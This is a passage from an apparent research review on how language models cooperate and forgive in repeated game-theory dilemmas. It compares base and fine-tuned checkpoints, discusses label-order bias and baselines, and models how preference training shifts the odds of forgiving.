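A forgiveness rate doesn't show what a model does when nobody has defected. Each round of a two-player game has four possible outcomes, so a fuller measure gives the player's chance of cooperating after each one. Payne and Alloui-Cros call these four probabilities the player's strategic fingerprint. The table shows the fingerprints of some strategies and of two players that ignore the game. The version of generous tit-for-tat in the table forgives a third of defections. Win-stay, lose-shift cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise.

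| Player | Both cooperated | Only the partner defected | Only the player defected | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 100% | 33% | 100% | 33% |
| Grim trigger | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Always cooperate | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Coin-flipper | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the first label, which means "cooperate" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
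| Always picks the first label, which means "defect" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A player can look forgiving in the two middle columns but not in the last one, or the reverse. Win-stay, lose-shift, for example, never cooperates straight after being exploited but always cooperates after mutual defection. A rate that pools all rounds in which the partner defected would hide this difference.

The coin-flipper scores 50% on forgiveness, more than generous tit-for-tat and more than GPT-4o-mini in any of the tournaments described earlier. A model that always picks the first label scores 100% if that label means cooperation, though neither it nor the coin-flipper responds to its partner. The label-picker's four figures also match those of an unconditional cooperator exactly, so playing more rounds with the same labels won't distinguish the two. Swapping the labels distinguishes them because the label-picker's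 figures drop to zero.

Fontana and colleagues accounted for this kind of problem by calculating the same behavioural scores for a player that made random choices against the same partners. A base model's forgiveness score needs a similar baseline, since a model that has not understood the game may behave much like a random player.

Four probabilities are not enough in games with more than two players. Liu and colleagues used a three-player prisoner's dilemma, in which zero, one or two of the other players may have defected in the previous round and the player itself may have cooperated or defected, making six cases. They publish overall cooperation rates, not the rates for each case, so their main results are only indirect evidence about forgiveness.

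### Does the choice respond to anything?

One test is whether a player's choice changes with the partner's last move when the player's own last move stays the same. The difference between the first two columns of the table measures this after the player has cooperated, and the difference between the last two measures it after the player has defected. Both differences are zero for the coin-flipper and the label-picker, 100 percentage points for tit-for-tat, and 67 for generous tit-for-tat.

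Both are worth calculating. Gemini 2.5 Flash responded to its partner when it had been cooperating itself, as its 9% rate after being exploited, against 93% overall, shows. Its rates after its own defections, 16% if its partner had cooperated and 15% if not, would alone suggest a player that ignores its partner. With 100 independent choices behind each percentage, chance alone can produce a difference of up to about 14 points between two percentages near 50%, but choices within one game are not fully independent.

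The other test is whether the choice changes with the payoffs. In the three-player prisoner's dilemma of Liu and colleagues, a cooperator pays a cost to give each of the other two players a benefit. They kept the cost fixed, lowered the combined benefit from 2.4 to 1.1 times the cost, and fitted a straight line to the cooperation rates. A player that weighs costs and benefits should cooperate less as the benefit shrinks. A player that chooses at random or by the option's label would show no change, and several of their base models showed almost none.

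A straight-line fit can miss a response that changes direction. In a game about sharing a common resource, DeepSeekMath's base model cooperated in about 98%, 83%, 84% and 98% of decisions as restraint required a larger sacrifice. The fitted change was zero, although the rate fell by 15 points before recovering. A base model may be reacting to the particular numbers in the prompt without treating them as incentives, so the direction of the change matters as well as its size.

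Both tests are needed. Tit-for-tat ignores the payoffs but always copies its partner's last move. A base model could pass the partner test by continuing a pattern, such as by choosing whichever label appears most often in the visible history. It would cooperate after much cooperation and defect after much defection, which looks like reciprocity, and swapping the labels would not detect this. Comparing rounds in which only the model defected with rounds in which only its partner did can help distinguish the two. Each label appears once in either kind of round, so a model that only counts labels treats them alike, whereas tit-for-tat defects only after its partner defected.

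### Self-play, scripted partners and identical records

The choice of partner determines what a difference between two checkpoints can mean.

| Design | What it isolates | What remains mixed together |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | The cooperation that copies of one checkpoint produce together | The model's responses, its partners' responses and the resulting history |
| Scripted partner | The model's play against a known rule | The model's responses and the effects of its own earlier moves |
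| Identical past records | The next choice, given the same history | Little, but the choice has no consequences in later rounds |

Self-play shows what happens when many copies of a model interact, but it is a poor measure of forgiveness because a small difference in how often players break mutual cooperation can grow into a large difference in total cooperation over many rounds. Suppose two checkpoints respond to defection identically. They each cooperate 30% of the time after a round in which only one player defected, and 10% after mutual defection. But the first continues mutual cooperation 99% of the time and the second 90%. In long two-player self-play, the first cooperates in about 67% of its moves and the second in about 26%. Someone who saw only these totals might conclude that the first was much more forgiving.

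Self-play between very cooperative copies produces too few defections to measure how players respond to them. If two players each cooperate 99% of the time, independently of each other, a 200-round game contains on average only about two rounds in which a given player cooperates and its partner defects.

A scripted partner can defect whenever the test requires it. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* uses 13 scripts for its cooperation games, some of which help check a model's understanding. One always plays the opposite of the model's last move. With Axelrod's payoffs, a model that keeps cooperating with this partner gets 0 points a round after the first, and one that keeps defecting gets 5. Cooperation here suggests habit or a failure to work out the partner's rule. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, the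 partner changes strategy mid-game, so a model's play after the change can be compared with its play before.

Most scripted partners react to the model's moves, so two checkpoints soon face different histories. A tit-for-tat partner, for example, will defect more against the checkpoint that defects more. A partner that follows a fixed schedule, such as Akata's one-time defector, makes the same moves against every checkpoint, but the histories still differ because they include the model's own moves.

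Showing every model the same record of past play also removes that difference. Liu and colleagues wrote seven patterns of past play and showed each checkpoint the last 2, 10 or 40 rounds, or no history at all, before asking for a single choice. In one pattern, everybody cooperates for 20 rounds and then only the model's own player does, which is close to a direct test of the response to betrayal. In another, nobody cooperates for 20 rounds and then everybody does. The published results average over all 22 conditions, so they do not show the response to betrayal separately. Liu and colleagues also took records from real games and compared the choices made when the record was shown with those made when it was hidden, but only for the SFT and final checkpoints, not the base models.

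One weakness of a fixed record is that it attributes to the model moves it might never have made. A checkpoint that almost always cooperates may see a history in which its player defected 40 times. Its next choice then depends partly on whether it continues the recorded behaviour or returns to its own. Base models may be especially inclined to continue the recorded behaviour because they learned to continue text.

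## Do fine-tuned models cooperate more than the base models they came from?

Fine-tuned models cooperate less on average than their base models, at least among small open models that play against copies of themselves. Liu and colleagues found that average cooperation was lower than in the base models both after SFT and at the end of the preference or reward training that followed. This held in all six of their two-option games. But much of the drop comes from three base models that cooperated in almost every round whatever the payoffs, perhaps because they favoured one option's label. When those three models and their fine-tuned versions are excluded, average cooperation in one of the main games rises after fine-tuning.

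### Seven games and 21 checkpoints

Each of the seven lineages has a base model, an SFT model and a final checkpoint, with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. All the final checkpoints except DeepSeekMath's come from preference fine-tuning, so the averages for "final" models below do not reflect preference fine-tuning alone.

Every checkpoint played the same seven games in the same 84 payoff settings. The donation game is the three-player prisoner's dilemma described earlier. The table shows the points a player gets per round in one tested setting for each of five games. The last column gives the payoff for defecting while both other players cooperate.

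| Game | Cooperative choice | Everyone cooperates | Nobody cooperates | Lone defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donation | Pay 0.6 so that each of the two others gains 0.6 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| Public goods | Give up 1 point so that every player, the giver included, gets 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Common pool | Take 1 unit of a shared resource instead of 1.5 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| Volunteer's dilemma | Pay 1.5 so that everyone gets 4, which one volunteer is enough to secure | 2.5 | 0 | 4.0 |
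| Assurance | Join a project that needs two members instead of taking a safe 3 points | 3.6 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

In the first three games, defecting earns more in the current round whatever the others do. In the volunteer's dilemma, a player does best by volunteering if nobody else will. In the assurance game, joining involves no sacrifice if the others also join, so a player only needs to be confident that they will.

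The sixth game with two options is a trust game, in which an investor decides whether to hand over 10 points and two trustees decide whether to return some of the proceeds. In the seventh game, the traveler's dilemma, two players each name an amount. Both receive the lower amount, plus a bonus for the player who claimed less and minus a penalty for the player who claimed more. If one player claims 9 and the other 8, the first might get 6.3 and the second 9.7. High claims are the cooperative choice, and Liu and colleagues report them separately because players choose from many amounts rather than two options.

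For each payoff setting, copies of one checkpoint played ten games of 200 rounds, five with a history limit of two rounds and five with a limit of 40, for a total of 17,640 repeated games. Each checkpoint also made 20 one-shot decisions per setting, with no history or mention of future rounds. The averages give every lineage equal weight.

### Average cooperation with 40 visible rounds

These are the average cooperation rates at the 40-round limit:

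| Game | Base | SFT | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donation | 54% | 14% | 10% |
| Common pool | 65% | 31% | 23% |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 76% | 47% | 40% |
| Public goods | 58% | 38% | 37% |
| Assurance | 87% | 76% | 78% |

Cooperation in the trust game follows the same order, with both fine-tuned stages below the base model. The drop is largest in the donation game, where defecting is always better for the player, and smallest in the assurance game, where joining is better if others join. We would expect this pattern if fine-tuned models responded more to their own incentives.

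The traveler's dilemma doesn't fit that account. On a scale from the lowest allowed claim (0) to the highest (100), base models claimed about 40 on average, SFT models 67 and final models 62. A player always earns more by undercutting a high claim by one step than by matching it, so a model that followed its incentives closely would have moved towards lower claims.

A group earns less when its members cooperate less. In the donation setting above, players average 2.32 points a round when they cooperate 53% of the time and 2.05 when they cooperate 9% of the time. Liu and colleagues found lower average earnings at both fine-tuned stages in the donation and public-goods games. This result was more consistent across lineages in the donation game.

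*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* cites meta-analyses in which people cooperated in about 37% of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas and contributed 37.7% of their money in public-goods games. The fine-tuned models' averages match the human figure in public-goods games but are far below 37% in donation games. The comparison is rough and the match means little, because people and models faced different payoffs and numbers of rounds.

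### Responses to the payoffs

On average, fine-tuned models also adjusted more to the payoffs than base models. In the public-goods game, the amount each player gets back per contributed point ranged from 0.8 down to 0.4, which triples the net loss from contributing. Over that range, the fitted cooperation rate fell by 3 percentage points for base models and by about 10 for both SFT and final models. In the assurance game, as the reward for success shrank, the fitted rate fell by 8 percentage points for SFT models and 12 for final models, but did not fall for base models.

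In the donation game, where only the others' gain varies, cooperation fell by only about 2 percentage points at the fine-tuned stages, but these models rarely cooperated to begin with. The final models' cooperation rate fell by about a quarter in both the donation game, from 11.7% to 8.7%, and the public-goods game, from 42% to 31%.

Individual lineages can differ greatly from these averages. In the public-goods game, the base model Llama-3.1 contributed 98% of the time at every payoff, while the SFT model trained from it, Tülu-3-SFT, fell from 51% to 26% as the cost of contributing rose. In the volunteer's dilemma, by contrast, fine-tuning weakened OLMo-3's response to incentives. As the cost of volunteering rose from one-eighth to seven-eighths of the benefit, the base model's rate of volunteering fell from 83% to 30%, a larger change than for any other checkpoint in that game. The rates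 for its SFT and final models changed less than a third as much.

### How much do the lineages differ?

The table gives each lineage's cooperation rate in two games, averaged over payoffs. The base model's name comes first where it differs from the fine-tuned models' name.

| Lineage | Public goods: base | SFT | Final | Donation: base | SFT | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 100% | 38% | 36% | 100% | 10% | 5% |
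| DeepSeekMath | 99% | 36% | 4% | 96% | 9% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1 / Tülu 3 | 98% | 38% | 30% | 89% | 14% | 6% |
| Mistral / Zephyr | 48% | 54% | 89% | 48% | 27% | 15% |
| InternLM2 | 37% | 39% | 46% | 42% | 31% | 35% |
| Qwen3 / Nemotron-Cascade | 16% | 53% | 41% | 1% | 4% | 3% |
| OLMo-3 | 10% | 7% | 13% | 2% | 0% | 1% |

In the public-goods game, the final model contributed more than its base in four of seven lineages, although OLMo-3's 3-point rise is well within the variation between its runs. In the donation game, the final model cooperated less than its base in six of the seven, though the difference for OLMo-3 is tiny.

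Preference fine-tuning with DPO made Zephyr cooperate more in the public-goods game but less in the donation game. Public-goods contributions rose from about 48% in the base model to between 52% and 57% after SFT, then to between 84% and 91% after DPO, depending on the payoff. Donation-game cooperation fell from about 48% in the base model to between 25% and 32% after SFT, then to between 12% and 19% after DPO.

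The payoffs can't explain this, because in some settings the two games have the same incentives. Take a public-goods game with three players in which each contributed point returns 0.5 to everybody. A contributor gives up 1 and gets 0.5 back, for a net cost of 0.5, and each of the other two gains 0.5. In the donation game, when the combined benefit is twice the cost, a cooperator who pays 0.5 would also give each of the others 0.5. The only differences are a fixed starting amount and the scale of the points. Yet the final Zephyr model contributed 90% of the time in the first game and cooperated 14% of the time in the second. (The 90% averages groups of three and five players, so the rate for three must be at least 80%.)

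The two games differ in how the prompt describes the choice. Contributing to a shared pool may more closely resemble the helpful behaviour rewarded in Zephyr's preference data than giving up some of one's own payoff to benefit others does, but Liu and colleagues did not test this. At these payoffs, the average final model also contributed 36% of the time in the public-goods game and cooperated 9% of the time in the donation game, compared with 57% and 53% for the average base model.

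A cooperation rate in one game is therefore weak evidence of a general disposition to cooperate. The gap between SFT and base models also varies much more across lineages than across payoff settings. Differences between lineages account for 91% of the variation in the public-goods game and 90% in the common-pool game. Averaged over lineages, SFT models cooperated less than base models in 66 of the 68 two-option settings, and final models did so in 64. Every setting uses the same seven lineages, so these results are closer to seven independent observations than to 68.

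The change in cooperation from base to SFT across the seven lineages averages −20 points in the public-goods game (95% confidence interval about −58 to +17) and −40 points in the donation game (about −79 to −1). These intervals are calculated from the published lineage figures and are rough because the gaps fall into two clusters rather than around a single average. The donation-game result is firmer, but it also depends on how one interprets the highest cooperation rates among the base models.

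### Were the base models cooperating at all?

SmolLM2's base model cooperated in at least 99% of decisions in all five games in the first table, at every payoff. The DeepSeekMath base model cooperated in about 96% or more of decisions in four games, and the Llama-3.1 base model in 97% or more in three. InternLM2's base model also varied little between games but cooperated less, at 35% to 46% in all five. It joined the assurance project no more often than it made a donation, although only the donation required a sacrifice. Mistral's base model cooperated in 47% to 51% of decisions in three games.

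A preference for one label or position could produce such flat rates. Liu and colleagues do not describe checking for this, and their appendices give the full payoff rules but not the prompts.

SmolLM2's play in the traveler's dilemma suggests that it may favor whichever option is listed first. A strongly cooperative player would make high claims in that game, but SmolLM2's base model averaged only about 4 on the scale from 0 to 100. If the prompts listed cooperation first and the claims from lowest to highest, a model that always chose the first option would cooperate fully in the other games and make the lowest claim in this one. The paper's payoff tables use that order, but the prompts may not. A preference for small numbers could also explain the low claims, but not the contributions and donations.

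Liu and colleagues defend their base results by noting that base models follow the same procedure as the others. They add that two base models, InternLM2's and Qwen3's, cooperated less when they could see more history, so some base models respond to what has happened. This is good evidence against the claim that no base model responds to the prompt, but it doesn't support the results for SmolLM2, DeepSeekMath and Llama-3.1, which account for about nine-tenths of the average drop between base and SFT in the donation game. SmolLM2's average cooperation did not change at all with the longer history.

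Recalculating the averages without those three lineages gives:

| Game | Base | SFT | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donation | 23% | 16% | 13% |
| Common pool | 45% | 27% | 25% |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 59% | 52% | 50% |
| Public goods | 28% | 38% | 47% |
| Assurance | 77% | 69% | 75% |

The drop remains in the common-pool game, shrinks to 10 points or less in three others, and becomes a 19-point rise in the public-goods game. These estimates are no better than the originals, since removing lineages because their base models had high cooperation rates is bound to lower the base average. If those models really were cooperating, the original figures are right. Running the games again with the labels swapped would show whether they were, and would take little effort.

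Two base models, Qwen3 and OLMo-3, seem to respond to the incentives of each game. Qwen3 cooperated in about 1% of donation decisions, 16% of public-goods decisions and nearly 100% of assurance decisions, and it volunteered less often when volunteering reduced its payoff more. OLMo-3's rates follow a similar order. A model that always chose the option in the same position could produce these rates only if the position of the cooperative option changed from game to game.

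These are also the most recent of the seven base models, so their pretraining text may well include examples of assistant behaviour, which would make them less clean baselines. Still, both almost always defected in the donation game before the study's fine-tuning, and SFT and later training changed their cooperation rates by less than 4 points. The two base models that most clearly follow incentives hardly cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, so fine-tuning had little cooperation to remove.

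### One decision and 200 rounds

The effect of the last training stage depends on whether the game is repeated. Liu and colleagues subtracted the SFT model's cooperation rate from the final model's, first for one-shot decisions and then for repeated play with 40 visible rounds:

| Game | One-shot difference (points) | Repeated difference (points) | Lineages in which the difference fell |
|---|---|---|---|
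| Public goods | +8.6 | −0.8 | 5 of 7 |
| Common pool | +3.5 | −7.1 | 5 of 7 |
| Volunteer's dilemma | +2.7 | −7.3 | 7 of 7 |
| Donation | −1.7 | −4.2 | 4 of 7 |
| Assurance | +1.9 | +1.6 | 3 of 7 |

After the last training stage, models are more generous in one-shot public-goods decisions, but not when the game is repeated. In the common-pool game and the volunteer's dilemma, they cooperate slightly more than before that stage in one-shot play, but less in repeated play. Only the prompts for the repeated games mention future rounds and a long-run goal, so some of this change could come from the instructions rather than from how partners behave.

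The strongest evidence comes from the volunteer's dilemma, where the difference fell by similar amounts in every lineage. The public-goods result is much less reliable. Its average difference of −0.8 in repeated play includes a fall of 32 points for DeepSeekMath and a rise of 35 for Zephyr. Without DeepSeekMath, whose last stage did not train on preferences, the other six final models contribute an average of 4.4 points more than their SFT models in repeated play. About half of the one-shot advantage from preference fine-tuning may therefore remain when that game is repeated.

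These comparisons start from SFT, so they don't show whether final models cooperate more than base models in a single decision. Liu and colleagues publish one-shot cooperation rates for a base model only in the Nemotron lineage, which they followed through seven stages. Averaged over the five games, the base model and the preference-tuned model both cooperated in about 55% of one-shot decisions, and the SFT model in 40%. With 40 visible rounds, the preference-tuned model cooperated 7 percentage points less than the base model.

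### Other comparisons of base and chat models

*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) compares the base and chat versions of Llama-3-8B on the two-player prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos used a logit lens, which converts the network's internal state after each layer into probabilities for the next token, and looked only at the two action words. In the base model, the probability of "Cooperate" rose to about 99% in the late layers and stayed high to the end. In the chat model, it rose to 95% but dropped to 39% in the last layer. They conclude that the model leans towards cooperation before assistant training, and that this training restrains the tendency.

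This agrees with the direction of the results for Llama-3.1 and Tülu 3, but the two studies may share a weakness. The prompt listed "Cooperate" before "Defect", and Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested other labels on chat models but not on the base model. Three larger chat models, with 32 to 72 billion parameters, cooperated in every round when the options were called Cooperate and Defect and the models had to answer with a single word. When the options were called Circle and Square, the same models cooperated in 36% to 52% of rounds. Cooperation by the chat version of Llama-3-8B rose from 2% to 72% with the new names, but its new prompt also described the game more neutrally. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos examined this model's layers on further games with the neutral names, the pattern across layers depended on which label came first, regardless of the game's structure.

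In the donation game, the larger models cooperated far more than the small fine-tuned models, so the results of Liu and colleagues may not extend beyond 8 billion parameters. However, no one compared the larger models with their own base versions. Llama-3-70B went from cooperating in every round to defecting in nearly every round when it reasoned step by step before choosing. Liu and colleagues had all their models write a rationale first, which may partly explain the low cooperation rates of their fine-tuned models.

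Small chat models differ widely even when the labels stay the same. In *M-CARE*, Jeong (2026) found that Mistral 7B and EXAONE 3.5 8B cooperated in every round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, while Llama 3.1 8B cooperated in 71% of rounds. Jeong proposed comparing base and chat versions to isolate the effect of RLHF. The 71% is far above the 2% for the chat version of Llama-3-8B, which could be due to the different model version or the different prompts.

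*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* reports that a model's provider explains more of the variation in cooperation than the model's size, generation or reasoning ability, and attributes the differences to the providers' training. Like the earlier comparisons between chat models, this comparison cannot separate the effects of assistant training from those of pretraining.

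Other studies of base and chat models measure how well the models predict people's choices rather than how much the models cooperate. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) uses a large collection of responses from psychological experiments, including repeated two-player games and a public-goods game. Base models from the Qwen3, OLMo 3 and Llama 3 families predicted these responses better than their post-trained versions did, whatever the training objective or model size. This agrees with the results of Shapira and colleagues for repeated games.

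The prediction results suggest that base models can use a record of play when the text presents it as the behaviour of people in an experiment. If so, the flat cooperation rates of some base models may be due as much to prompts written for assistants as to a lack of ability.

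## Does forgiveness come from pretraining text?

Much of what a model learns about forgiveness probably comes from pretraining text, but nobody has shown that this text makes a model forgive. The main evidence is that base models predict people's choices in repeated games better than chat models do. But a model that predicts people's choices well may not make the same choices itself, and people retaliate as well as forgive. Experiments that change the training text come closer to testing the cause. They show that text can alter a model's social choices, but not yet that it makes a model more or less forgiving.

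### What people write about betrayal

Much of the text a base model learns from describes how people react when someone lets them down. Novels, court reports and advice columns are full of grudges, revenge, apologies and second chances. To predict such text well, a model has to learn when each reaction is likely. For example, people in these texts forgive an apparent accident more often than a third betrayal.

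If base models imitate people, they should retaliate and forgive about as often as people do in the situation the text describes. In the Harvard experiments of Fudenberg and colleagues, people who had retaliated went back to cooperating in 19% to 47% of cases, depending on how often moves went wrong. A base model that imitated these players would forgive at a rate within that range, and more often when a defection might have been an accident. A rate near zero or 100% would suggest another cause, such as the model following a textbook solution to the game or preferring one option's label.

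Lekeas and Stamatopoulos suggest that the base version of Llama-3-8B leans towards "Cooperate" because most human writing is cooperative in tone, though they did not measure this. Their tests of the chat version suggest a narrower cause, the word "Cooperate" itself. After a record of 5 to 24 rounds in which both players always defected, the chat version still gave "Cooperate" a probability of about 37%. When they renamed the options Circle and Square, it gave a probability of 85% to 93% to whichever action the record repeated, so the word "Cooperate" seems to have drawn it away from the pattern. The model may well have learned its tendency to choose the word in pretraining, but that would not show that it also learned how people reconcile after a quarrel.

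### Base models predict people better once a game is under way

Shapira and colleagues test much more directly whether base models have learned how people treat each other over time. They had 120 pairs of base and chat models predict 10,050 decisions that people made in four kinds of game. A model's score is the correlation between the probabilities it gave the options and the choices people made.

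| Game | What the person decided | Decisions | Base model better | Chat model better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Whether to accept a proposed split of money | 1,788 | 75 pairs | 4 pairs |
| Persuasion | Whether to buy a product the seller recommends | 3,180 | 32 pairs | 4 pairs |
| Negotiation | Whether to accept a price, reject it or deal with someone else | 1,182 | 25 pairs | 1 pair |
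| Repeated two-player games | Which of two moves to make | 3,900 | 81 pairs | 13 pairs |

Base models won 213 of the 235 comparisons. The number of pairs varies because Shapira and colleagues excluded pairs that failed the 80% rule described earlier and pairs in which neither model's correlation reached 0.3. Base models still won 380 of 480 comparisons without either rule.

Base models kept their lead over chat models when both received the same prompt format, as described earlier, and when the researchers reworded the task. Across ten wordings of the bargaining and negotiation games, base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons. A chat model that has to fill in a decision might give its own choice instead of a person's, but base models also won 105 to 3 with a wording that explicitly asked for a prediction of what a human participant had decided. Shapira and colleagues did not test the rewordings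 on the repeated two-player games, so chat models may still have been giving their own choices there.

Base models lost their lead over chat models when there were no earlier rounds to draw on. In the first round, chat models predicted better by 61 pairs to 32 in bargaining, 39 to 33 in negotiation and 30 to 23 in persuasion, although only the bargaining result clearly exceeds chance. From the second round on, base models predicted better by 82 pairs to 4 in bargaining, 56 to 1 in negotiation and 31 to 8 in persuasion. Chat models also predicted better on a separate set of 2,416 one-shot games, by 57 pairs to 14, and on choices between lotteries, by 62 to 28.

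Fine-tuning therefore did not always make the models worse at predicting people. In the one-shot games, chat models' predictions were closer than base models' to the Nash equilibrium, the combination of choices from which no player gains by changing alone, with average correlations of 0.41 and 0.28. People's choices also followed the equilibrium fairly well, with a correlation of 0.62. Shapira and colleagues conclude that assistant training moves a model's predictions towards how people ought to behave. This helps with simple decisions but makes predictions worse once people retaliate, bluff and build reputations.

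### From predicting people to forgiving

The result most relevant to forgiveness is the 81 to 13 in the repeated two-player games. The data come from a study by Akata and colleagues in which 195 people played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and ten of the Battle of the Sexes against GPT-4. In the Battle of the Sexes, two players want to make the same choice but disagree about which one, so nobody defects in the usual sense. Shapira and colleagues combined the two games into one score for each model, so there is no separate result for the prisoner's dilemma.

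The use of GPT-4 as the opponent also limits what these data can show about forgiveness. In the tests described earlier, GPT-4 did not defect first against a cooperative partner, and it never forgave a defection. If it played the same way here, it defected only against people who had defected first, and those who then returned to cooperating were making amends more than forgiving. Some participants faced a version of GPT-4 that predicted their move before choosing its own, which may have played differently. Even so, the data probably contain few unprovoked defections.

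Correlation also ignores the overall level of cooperation. Suppose people cooperate 90% of the time after a partner cooperates and 30% after a partner defects. A model that predicts 15% and 5% gets the same correlation as one that predicts 90% and 30%, because each of its predictions is one-sixth as large. If the two models played by these probabilities, the second would forgive a defection six times as often as the first. A high correlation shows that a model has learned when people are more likely to cooperate, but not how often they do.

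Base models might also do well by continuing patterns. People often repeat their last move, so a model that copied it could predict the next one fairly well without having learned anything about reciprocity. That would explain why their lead disappears in the first round, when there is no pattern to continue. But copying cannot explain the bargaining results. A bargaining game ends when someone accepts, so anyone still deciding has rejected every earlier offer. A model that copied the last answer would predict rejection every time, and its predictions would not correlate with people's decisions. Base models must have used something else there, such as the size of the offer or how the bargaining had gone, but copying remains a possible explanation in the prisoner's dilemma.

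The difference in the repeated two-player games was also small. The typical gap in correlation was 0.04 for the smallest models and 0.11 for the largest, compared with 0.22 and 0.36 in bargaining. Only four pairs included a model whose correlation reached 0.5. Even a perfect model of people's probabilities would have a correlation below 1, because single decisions are partly unpredictable.

The Qwen3 and OLMo-3 base models that Liu and colleagues tested almost always defected in the donation game, although base models from both families predict people's responses better than their chat versions do. A base model may therefore have learned how people forgive without playing that way itself.

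### Evidence from a wider range of experiments

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* tests whether the advantage of base models extends beyond games. Its dataset, Psych-201, consists of text transcripts from hundreds of psychological experiments, with 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. Each transcript covers one person's whole session, and the models predict only that person's responses.

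The measure is the negative log-likelihood, which penalises a model for giving a low probability to what the person did. If someone cooperates, the penalty is 0.36 if the model gave that choice a 70% probability and 4.6 if it gave it 1%. Unlike correlation, this measure depends on the level of the predictions, so a model that predicts far too little cooperation will score badly.

The disadvantage of post-trained models varied with the type of training:

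| Type of post-training | Average disadvantage (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|
| Following instructions | 0.11 |
| Reasoning | 0.14 |
| Processing images | 0.07 |

Cohen's d divides the average difference by the spread of the scores, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 a small effect. These differences are therefore consistent but slight. (They are larger in recent generations of Qwen models, which matters for whether behaviour holds from one version to the next.)

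Post-trained models often put nearly all their probability on one answer, which makes their predictions worse when people's answers vary. Binz and colleagues found that, in experiments with a fixed set of options, post-trained models' most likely answer was also right less often than the base model's. Overconfidence alone wouldn't cause this, so it explains at most part of the gap.

Only seven of the roughly 110 studies added since the dataset's previous edition are classed as economic games, and the largest gaps were in language and reasoning tasks. The seven include the repeated games of Akata and colleagues, so the two studies partly rely on data from the same people for the prisoner's dilemma. Both find that base models generally predict human behaviour better, but they do not provide two independent findings about forgiveness.

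Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model fine-tuned on people's responses from an earlier part of the dataset. Fine-tuning improved its predictions of people's responses by an average of 0.28 on tasks it had not seen in training. Whether further training makes a model less human-like therefore depends on what that training rewards.

### How preference training could change the odds of forgiving

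Shapira and colleagues explain the loss with a standard result about preference fine-tuning. As described earlier, this training raises the expected reward while penalising the model for moving away from its starting point. Let b be the starting model's probability of forgiving a defection, p the trained model's probability, and d the extra reward for forgiving over retaliating. Apart from a constant, training then maximises

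p × d − β × [p × ln(p/b) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − b))]

The part in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. The number β sets how heavily that distance counts. Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

p/(1 − p) = b/(1 − b) × exp(d/β)

Training multiplies the odds of forgiving by a fixed factor. With more than two possible answers, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β).

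Suppose a base model forgives 40% of the time, forgiving earns 1 more unit of reward than retaliating, and β is 0.5. The starting odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. The factor is exp(2), or about 7.4, which raises the odds to 4.9 and the probability to about 83%. If the judges prefer retaliation by the same amount, because they consider it the correct strategy, the odds fall to 0.09 and the probability to about 8%. Other starting points give:

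| Base model forgives | Judges favour forgiving | Judges favour retaliating |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 7% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 45% | 1.5% |
| 40% | 83% | 8% |
| 90% | 99% | 55% |

Pretraining supplies the starting probability of forgiveness, and assistant training raises or lowers it according to the judges' preferences. This kind of training can't create a response that the base model never gives, but a language model rarely gives any option a probability of exactly zero, so this limit rarely applies. With β at 0.1 instead of 0.5, the same preference would raise forgiveness from 1% to over 99%. It would then be misleading to say that forgiveness came from pretraining, even though the result depends on the initial 1%.

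The formula also shows how general agreeableness can look like forgiveness. A base model might cooperate 90% of the time after its partner cooperates and 40% after its partner defects. If judges reward cooperation equally in both cases, the rates become 99% and 83%. The model now forgives twice as often, but it is also easier to exploit, because the gap between the two rates has shrunk from 50 percentage points to about 15.

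It is hard to guess whether the judges prefer forgiveness. Shapira and colleagues describe the approved answers as cooperative, fair and socially appropriate, which would favour forgiveness. But they also find that chat models' predictions are closer to the Nash equilibrium, which in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is to defect. "Normative" can mean kind or strategically correct, and in this game the two conflict. Judges who approve of patience in a conversation about a friend may also approve of an answer that solves a game-theory exercise by defecting.

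The calculation also assumes perfect training, and real training may not reach the end point it gives. The judges rate whole answers to users' questions, and only experiments can show how their preferences carry over to moves in a game. The formula doesn't cover SFT, which imitates example answers without a reward. In the results of Liu and colleagues, most of the drop in cooperation was already there after SFT. The formula usually starts from the SFT model, so the model's probability of forgiving may have changed well before preference training begins.

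### The case for assistant training

Some researchers give assistant training the larger role. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* attributes strategic competence to the mathematical and logical text that all pretraining collections share. It attributes differences in cooperation to each provider's own training, mainly RLHF and constitutional AI, in which a model learns from judgments based on written principles. This would explain the pattern in the paper's title. But providers also choose different pretraining text, so the study cannot separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training.

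In one of its results, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after its partner had defected than after its partner had cooperated. This is hard to explain if chat models simply reproduce human reciprocity. Stories of reconciliation in pretraining text could explain some cooperation after a defection, but are unlikely to explain why the model cooperated more than it did after cooperation. Assistant training may have taught the model to placate difficult users, but nobody has tested this explanation.

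*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a more theoretical argument. It suggests that post-training has an effect similar to the pressures that shaped human communication, because it rewards helpful answers and penalises failure to follow what the user intends. The paper uses "cooperation" to mean working with someone to be understood, and it tests whether models can follow what other people believe. A model can be very good at this and still defect in every round of a game, particularly if the user has asked it to maximise its score.

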